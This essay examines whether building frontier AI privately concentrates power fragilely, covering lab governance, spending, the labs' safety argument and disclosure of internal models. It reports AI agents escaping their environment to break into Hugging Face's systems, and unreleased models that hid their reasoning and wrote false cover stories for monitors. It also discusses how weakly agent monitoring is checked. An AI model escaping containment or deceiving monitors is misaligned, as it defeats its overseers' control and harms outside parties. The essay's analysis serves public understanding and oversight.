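# Does building frontier AI privately in the name of safety create fragile concentrations of power?

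## Who builds frontier AI and what the dispute is about

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These systems write software, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A small number of companies, usually called labs, build them in private. Each lab decides what to train, tests the result, uses it internally and may later release it to the public. Outsiders see only what the lab chooses to disclose or is legally required to disclose.

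Several labs hold that it is safer for them to build frontier AI privately than to leave it to others who might build it. Critics answer that this gives a handful of people a great deal of power and leaves everyone else having to trust them. Much of the dispute is about who can do what inside a company, and at what stage of a model's development and use.

### How a model gets from training to release

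A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of text and other data, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug or proving a theorem, a person or another program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Training occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model, so labs guard their weights closely. A company can therefore have a working model well before anyone outside knows about it.

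OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's path into three stages. During research, the model runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. In internal deployment, the company's staff use it for their work. In external deployment, customers can use it. A model can stay in internal deployment for months or permanently.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after it. The policies differ in detail. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model at "High" would significantly widen an existing route to severe harm,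 which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing such a model. A model at "Critical" would open a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development too.

An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can decide without the group, which, in the framework's wording, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board sits above the chief executive and can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports.

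*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its AI agents left their intended environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote in May 2026 to satisfy Californian and European rules, still refers readers to the 2025 text for who decides.

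OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that its new model, Astra, had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. That same month, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, an Axios article, reported the release and talk among OpenAI's leaders that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as good as skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, was arriving. OpenAI had defined the threshold, judged that Astra met it and set the safeguards, and its own rules gave its chief executive the decision to release the model.

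The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal models only in some cases, where the concern is that a model might evade human oversight. Yet some problems first appear during internal use. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff a model built for long-running tasks, and they saw failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. It afterwards described the episode publicly in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

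The company has since proposed checks that start earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. In November, it brought in four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to assess its models and monitoring from inside the company, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

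### The companies, and why there are so few

As of December 2026, the three leading labs are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Google DeepMind (which makes Gemini). Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, follow. The group of leading developers changes slowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a safety index from the summer of 2025 that graded the same seven companies named here.

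Money is a large part of the explanation. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) added up what the four biggest data centre builders say they will spend on capital investment this year.

| Company | Capital spending forecast for 2026, as of October |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

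The total is nearly three times what it was two years ago, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. In the third quarter alone the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. This spending strains even these companies. Free cash flow, the money left over after investment, was negative that quarter at Amazon, Google and Meta, and over twelve months the four companies' combined figure fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. Google has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars on capital investment in 2027.

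These sums overstate the price of a single model, probably by a lot. Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud computing arm, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion third-quarter figure. Much of the AI capacity is used to serve customers rather than to train models. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the table because they rent most of their computing from companies like these. A newcomer could in principle rent too, but it would be bidding against firms with budgets of this size in a tight market. Microsoft trimmed its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

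Safety precautions add to the cost of frontier AI. OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, by Constantin's account, and eWeek reasonably infers in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* that such overheads raise the barrier to entry. If so, some precautions make it harder for smaller labs to enter the field.

### What "power" and "fragile" mean

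A concentration of power exists when a few people can make decisions that bind or greatly affect many, and others have little ability to refuse or reverse those decisions. Having only a few companies build frontier AI does not by itself meet this definition. A company could own most of the world's best models and still be unable to impose much on anyone if its customers could leave and a court could stop it. Grey and Segerie use a looser definition, in which power concentrates as fewer actors come to control AI capabilities. Their definition is easier to measure, but it leaves out whether others can refuse or reverse decisions.

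Control is fragile when the way it is used can get worse because one person, body or safeguard fails, or because one person or body changes its mind or falls under someone else's influence. Fragile control can still be strong and long-lasting. A dictator whom nobody can remove has a firm grip on a country, but his control is fragile if the country's safety depends on his staying sane.

People who argue about AI and power also tend not to distinguish between holding a capability, deciding how it is used, and being answerable for that decision. Holding a capability means having the model's weights and the chips to run them. Deciding how it is used means choosing who may use the model, for what, and whether it goes on sale. Being answerable means having to justify the decision to someone who can overturn it or impose a penalty.

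At OpenAI, the company holds the weights and the chief executive makes the decisions. The chief executive is accountable to a board, which is real accountability, but not to the public. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. Everyone who downloads the model and can run it has the capability and decides how to use it, and users who can't be traced are accountable to no one.

Access is another source of confusion, because using a model is different from controlling it. In OpenAI's *Our principles*, from April 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, contrasted a future in which "a small handful of companies" controls superintelligence with one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. He favoured the second and proposed to achieve it by putting general AI into as many hands as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* pointed out that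 this contrast omits a world of many competing providers. Under Altman's version, OpenAI can remain a central supplier. Its subscribers can use a very capable model, but the company can still alter, restrict or withdraw it.

### The critique and the reply

The critique of private development comes down to three claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that labs ask for trust only after the system exists. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo first posted in April 2025, is an early and full statement of it. He predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would keep their system secret for months, fearing a public backlash and rivals, while using it to build stronger successors. A few dozen people would work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly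 small group of executives and government officials would choose which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the newest systems can do, and outside scientists to be able to study them and criticise the case for their safety. He does not want labs to publish their weights, because terrorists could then use them. Events in September 2026 partly fit the pattern he described. Axios reported that OpenAI had disclosed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, so the model was already in use when the public learned what it could do. Testing the claim requires finding out what outsiders learn about such models, when they learn it, and whether they can still stop anything by then.

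Critics also say that power held this way is fragile. Kokotajlo once thought the best protection against bad people seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He changed his mind because he came to expect conditions chaotic enough to tempt good people too. In one of his examples, leaders who have made reckless decisions may fear a trial if they give up control, and may ask their AI systems how to avoid one. Whether the claim holds depends on how many things would have to go wrong before a lab's control became harmful, and on whether those failures are independent.

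The last claim is about advertising and doesn't depend on AGI being built. People now ask AI systems what to buy, what to read and what to do about their health. A company paid by advertisers has a motive to steer the answers, or to keep people talking longer than they intended. Google and Meta already get most of their revenue from advertising, and OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026. The motive alone doesn't prove that companies steer answers, so the claim needs evidence of how these systems affect users' choices.

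The labs reply that powerful AI is coming regardless, and that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic calls this position "a calculated bet" in a passage that Lawfare quotes. OpenAI adds that it will resist the consolidation of power by a few, chiefly by letting as many people as possible use what it builds.

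## The safety argument for building privately

Written out in full, the labs' reply is an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whichever developer abstains from building it.
2. Developers differ in how much care they take.
3. A careful lab at the frontier can do safety research, set norms that its rivals copy, and give lawmakers better information.
4. Dangerous models and their weights must stay out of the hands of people who would misuse them.
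5. So private development by careful labs lowers the total risk of catastrophe, compared with the realistic alternatives.

The premises are mostly empirical. Evidence could show, for example, that rivals ignore a careful lab's example, or that one lab's abstaining would delay everyone else by years. The premise about misuse also involves a value judgement, since keeping a model from criminals usually means restricting honest people too. Someone can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because it also requires that the good a careful lab does at the frontier outweigh the harm it does by being there. The lab may speed up its rivals, and its leaders acquire power that they could abuse.

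### OpenAI and the fear of Google

The argument is as old as OpenAI. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects this email and others made public through OpenAI's blog posts and Musk's lawsuit against the company.

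Musk shared the worry. In February 2016 he wrote that a DeepMind win would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he said that he and the others had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI. PC Gamer described Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, as a major theme of the court documents.

The founders' remedy also put a few people in charge. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

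Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, agreed that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, and thought it was fine not to share the science. For the time being, he favoured sharing everything because it helped with recruitment.

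By 2017 OpenAI needed far more money for chips, and the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted initial control, which he said would change quickly. In September Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman told him that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an AGI dictatorship, so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement. Musk replied that he'd had enough. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts that he left the board in February 2018 and later sued, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its founding aims as a nonprofit.

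### Anthropic and the race to the top

According to *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026), Dario Amodei left his job as a research executive at OpenAI because he feared that the lab didn't take AI's dangers seriously enough. In 2021 he and other former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which he still runs.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the reasons for starting another lab. It argues that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it. A lab that stayed far behind the frontier out of caution couldn't do this work. Anthropic also recognized that research done for safety might hasten the release of dangerous technology, so it generally didn't publish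 research on making models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and began releasing it once the gap with the best public models had narrowed.

Amodei now describes the strategy as a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he presents it as a middle way between refusing to build AI, which would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, and building it too fast, which would be reckless. Anthropic would try to build carefully, still succeed commercially, and get AI companies to compete on safety.

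In November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how one company's responsible practices are supposed to influence its competitors. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice made the difference. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. He adds that the strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

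He says the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly, but that its record still vindicates the strategy.

### Amodei's warning about companies like his own

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the actors he fears might use AI to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He calls this "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say.

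He reasons that AI companies control large data centres, train the best models and know most about using them. Some are also in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. They mainly lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Much of what a company would have to do to build an AI autocracy would therefore be illegal or look very suspicious, but some of it would not, such as using its products to brainwash its customers.

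Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is adequate for AI companies. He suggests that they publicly commit not to take certain actions, such as stockpiling military hardware or letting single individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability.

Amodei also worries about concentrated wealth. John D. Rockefeller's fortune came to about 2% of US GDP, and by January Musk's already exceeded the modern equivalent. Amodei can imagine the AI boom producing personal fortunes well into the trillions, which could let a small group in effect control government policy. All of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026) in February, Amodei said that power had become concentrated in AI companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that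 he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with it.

So the best-known defender of the safety argument accepts that private development creates a danger of its own. That danger should count toward the "total risk" in the argument's conclusion, but he doesn't estimate its size.

### What care looks like in practice

Biology provides the clearest evidence that developers differ in care and that some models need guarding. Amodei argues that the few people skilled enough to make a biological weapon rarely want to kill at random, while the people who do want to usually lack the skill and patience. A capable model could supply both. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas.

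Anthropic responded with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block output related to such weapons. These account for close to 5% of the total cost of serving users in some models. Some other companies have added classifiers too, Amodei writes, but not all, and nothing requires anyone to keep them. He fears a prisoner's dilemma in which companies remove them to save money. Elsewhere in the essay he accuses some AI companies of "disturbing negligence" over the sexualisation of children, which Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* read as a criticism of Musk's chatbot, Grok. Amodei is a competitor, so his opinion of other labs should carry less weight, but outsiders can test for themselves whether a model blocks requests for help with a weapon.

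It is less certain how much danger the classifiers avert. Amodei concedes that many would-be attackers might never use a model's help, because they are disturbed and impatient and such a project takes months. He considers this "very flimsy protection", since an attack only has to succeed once.

All of this supports keeping the weights private, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the classifier, but it doesn't support keeping quiet about what a model can do or how the lab tested it. Even Kokotajlo, who objects to building AGI in secret, doesn't want labs to publish their weights.

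### Another lab means another racer

A careful lab still has to compete, and competition can speed everyone up. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. The same team led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, according to Anthropic. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, but Google made chatbots an urgent priority only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. People who cared about safety probably brought the race forward, though nobody knows by how much.

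Anthropic's restraint also faded. In 2022 it held back a model to avoid speeding up the field. By September 2026, Karpf (2026) was describing it in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* as winning the AI race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that racing to superintelligence to lead a race to the top leads others to join both races. That is a poor trade if, as he believes, even the "top" is woefully inadequate. He also points out that a company can encourage a race to the top without being in first place. Amodei agrees, though he thinks the effect is weaker from further back.

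Defenders reply that rivals would have built similar systems almost as soon anyway, and that a leader's example changes what rivals do. There is some evidence for the second claim. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, a plan for assessing and containing catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, according to a Blockchain News summary of Anthropic's own review of the policy. But a leader can also set a bad example. After Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* expressed concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

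Inevitability isn't a complete answer either, because people can still hasten something that was bound to happen. Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. If an extra year matters that much, losing one to competition is seriously harmful. This objection is strongest against the decisions to start new labs in 2015 and 2021, when there were few serious competitors. It is weaker against staying in the race now, because several rivals are close behind and one lab's departure would change less.

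### Labs founded on distrust

OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google, and Anthropic's founders didn't trust OpenAI. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* traces this pattern of mistrust back to OpenAI's founding.

OpenAI's founders also believed they could influence other developers by example. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that the lab's biggest tool was "the moral high ground". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should do its best to remain a nonprofit, put increasing effort into safety, and keep other developers honest by leading by example. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he added. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm the following year.

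A defender can answer that rivalry is a protection. When a fact checker for *Wired* asked about OpenAI's philosophy in March 2016, Brockman argued that if many agents have about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. It's also possible that the people who left were right to leave, and that the world is safer because they have somewhere else to work.

The departures support the claim that developers differ in care, because some of the people who knew OpenAI best left over how much care it took. They also weaken an assumption that the argument depends on but rarely states, that a careful lab will stay careful. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they feared he would keep absolute control of AGI despite his intention at the time not to. The same doubt applies to any founder who promises to be responsible with a technology that doesn't exist yet.

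### Who decides whether a lab is careful enough

Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but objects that Anthropic both profits from the technology and judges how cautious it needs to be. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public and has been advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei, he writes, "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks that Anthropic's proposals for the industry all benefit Anthropic, and that it will revise them when they get in its way. He especially doubts the proposal for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab.

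Caution is sometimes profitable. Many of Anthropic's safety measures have also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which most businesses want. Fortune (2026) observed this in January when it called Amodei's essay partly a marketing message. The overlap between safety and what customers want is good evidence that a careful lab can survive commercially, but weaker evidence about safety measures that customers don't value. A bank gains from a model that follows instructions, but it gains little from a bioweapons classifier, whose benefit goes to everyone. Amodei similarly describes the classifiers as a problem of externalities that no single company can solve voluntarily.

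In Anthropic's defence, Amodei writes that it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term. Frazier recommends listening to Amodei because he knows the technology, while remembering that he has "significant skin in the game". Amodei has also advocated regulation since at least 2023, and in November he outlined principles for binding legislation, so he isn't asking the public to rely on goodwill alone.

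A lab's own account of its caution is therefore poor evidence that it is the careful developer the argument requires, though none of this shows that Anthropic is careless.

### When "someone worse will do it" justifies anything

In 2015 Altman could make this argument about Google. Anthropic could make it about OpenAI, American companies make it about China, and a Chinese developer could make it about America. If they all act on it, they create the race that each cites as its reason to build.

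The 2023 post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* proposed a way to limit the safety argument. It accepts that a lab might have respectable reasons to build something it considers dangerous, such as a less careful rival, competition from China, or the need to study large models. But it says the lab should publicly state those reasons and the specific, verifiable observations that would make it strongly consider stopping. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the lab is building reluctantly or would have built the system anyway.

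For a while Anthropic had something close to this. Its policy required it to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold of ability unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, and one executive said that promises binding only Anthropic made little sense with its rivals "blazing ahead". The company had applied the "someone worse will do it" argument to the rule that limited it. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would still stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That is a real condition, but outsiders can't check whether it has been met because it depends on what the company believes.

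The safety argument is hardest to dismiss when it is about China, since no American law binds Chinese developers. Amodei argued in January that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, questions whether this is an arms race at all. Even a country that cares only about itself wouldn't clearly benefit from going fast, because building the system first doesn't help if nobody can control it.

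The safety argument for building privately works when a worse developer really would build frontier AI otherwise, would do so about as soon, and would do more harm. A lab that relies on this argument should be able to give evidence for all three.

### How much of the argument survives

The claim that very powerful AI is inevitable holds up only partly, and Amodei's own change of mind is some of the best evidence. In January he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". In September he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, because AI was speeding up AI research and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the September plan. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had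 already called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Somebody will probably build very powerful AI, but the claim that excuses haste, that nobody can affect when it arrives, is much weaker.

The value of a careful lab's research depends on how hard the safety problem is. In 2023 Anthropic described three kinds of scenario. If safety turns out to be easy, a catastrophic failure is unlikely whoever builds the systems. If it is practically impossible, no amount of care makes very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to warn others and help prevent its development. A careful developer makes the most difference in the intermediate scenario, where the problem is hard but solvable.

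Access to strong models has helped safety researchers. Amodei says that studying the dangers of agents with the models of 2023 was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". But if he is right, researchers already have plenty to study, and the need for research is no longer much of a reason to hurry towards the next model.

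Some labs are more careful than others, though these differences can fade, and there is a strong case for guarding dangerous weights. Together with the value of frontier research, these are good reasons to want careful labs among the leaders. But it doesn't follow that a careful lab has to be in front, that its executives should decide whether they have been careful enough, or that the power it accumulates is a smaller danger than the ones it prevents.

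## How a gap opens between what labs have and what the public knows

A lab that builds frontier AI in private learns what a model can do before anyone else. Some delay is unavoidable, because testing takes time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The capability gap is the difference in ability between a lab's best internal model and the best model the public can use. In 2022 the gap gave OpenAI little help with its next model, because GPT-4 was poor at research. Current models do a good part of the research, so a lab with a better model than everyone else can use it to get further ahead.

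Lab staff start using a new model for their own work, sometimes before training has finished. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes Anthropic's disclosure that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Such a model writes code, generates training data and runs experiments for its successor, which therefore arrives sooner. The lab then decides whether to release the model, announce something it achieved, publish a few statistics or say nothing. By the time the public hears anything, staff may already be using the successor.

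Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

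### How much of the research AI already does

The fullest public account is *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It compiles what the labs have published about delegating AI research to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. The table gives the main figures, all from this report except OpenAI's August ratio, which is from *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026).

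| Lab | Measure | Figure in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Agents doing research and engineering at any one time | About 30,000 (August) |
| Anthropic | Share of newly merged code that Claude wrote | Over 90% (November) |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that AI "leads" | Under 1% (February), 26% (August) |
| OpenAI | Agent workdays per human workday in research | 3.1 (August), 5.7 (November) |
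| OpenAI | Share of internal coding-agent sessions that reach human safety review | 0.001–0.01% |

These numbers are easy to overinterpret because an agent workday is eight hours of running time, whether the agent finds something or spends the day retrying a failed job. Popular AI also notes that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). OpenAI's heaviest users were running up to $23,000 worth of agents a day.

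"Leads" means that an AI completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. Pistillo and colleagues treat the jump to 26% as a sign that labs are handing over high-level decisions, which goes further than this definition. They acknowledge elsewhere that people still make the consequential decisions about whether to go ahead. OpenAI likewise writes that people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

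The figures on human review are more worrying. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50, at most one in a million of the total. Reading so few isn't negligent in itself, since the monitors are supposed to pick out the cases that matter, but the monitors are AI systems too and may have the same blind spots as the agents. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how many planted flaws the human reviewers would catch.

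Oversight can also be too slow. In one incident OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' reasoning to become even harder to monitor. So the public knows less than the staff, who themselves see very little of what their agents do.

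### A doubling that outsiders couldn't see

From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. They saw internal performance data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included.

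Someone with only the public models could have missed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public data are consistent with Mythos being a single jump and the underlying pace staying the same. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. A debate about whether AI research was speeding up therefore depended partly on data that one of the interested parties held.

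Outsiders still can't check most of the evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a respectable reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and flag the redactions. But readers have to trust METR's account of the redacted evidence, and METR had to trust Anthropic about anything it wasn't shown.

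A summary can mislead even without redactions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess but left out that this estimate was close to 2 and could be too low.

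METR has also disagreed with Anthropic on substance. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report could hardly have reached that view.

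### What labs disclose about internal use

Labs disclose more than they did a few years ago. Anthropic published benchmark results for Mythos before releasing it, and reported that staff who used a preview version felt about four times as productive. OpenAI has written that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside labs, and now regularly publishes figures on how its researchers use agents.

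What remains patchy is the information an outsider would need to judge the risk. Charnock and colleagues list what they think labs should report:

- how internal models differ in ability from the public ones, and how much computing power they get
- how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- how the lab has tried to defeat its own safeguards
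- who has access, and which uses the lab forbids

Each lab currently chooses what to measure and when to report it. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of agent transcripts, for example, so Pistillo and colleagues had to work it out from the number of flags. Labs also report on individual models, but those reports describe a model when it goes on sale and leave out how the lab organises its research. Existing laws require some reporting on internal use, but they don't determine what the public gets to see.

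Disclosing more has real drawbacks. News that a lab has moved much of its computing power to internal research could push rivals to do the same, and a detailed description of safeguards could help an attacker, or a misbehaving model, get round them. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and sending the sensitive details to regulators and trusted auditors. This seems right for most of their list, but it's less clear that auditors could do much with the details yet. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Without such methods, safety standards end up resting on opaque judgement (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*).

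### Models that staff think are too dangerous to release

In November, people inside the labs began to worry openly about this gap. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the monitors.

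Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought training should stop altogether. Several employees said executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts the company. Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

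The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how much of the staff they speak for. But neither company denied that the stronger models exist, and there is plenty of public evidence that they do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also carried out the Hugging Face hack. In both cases, the public learned what a model could do after it had already done it.

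### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo expected much of this in the essay that AI Futures Project published in 2025. He guessed that the public typically heard about a new frontier ability three to nine months after it first existed, and he thought labs would keep AGI secret for longer. He also expected security to limit knowledge of the newest systems to a few teams, and automated research to need fewer people.

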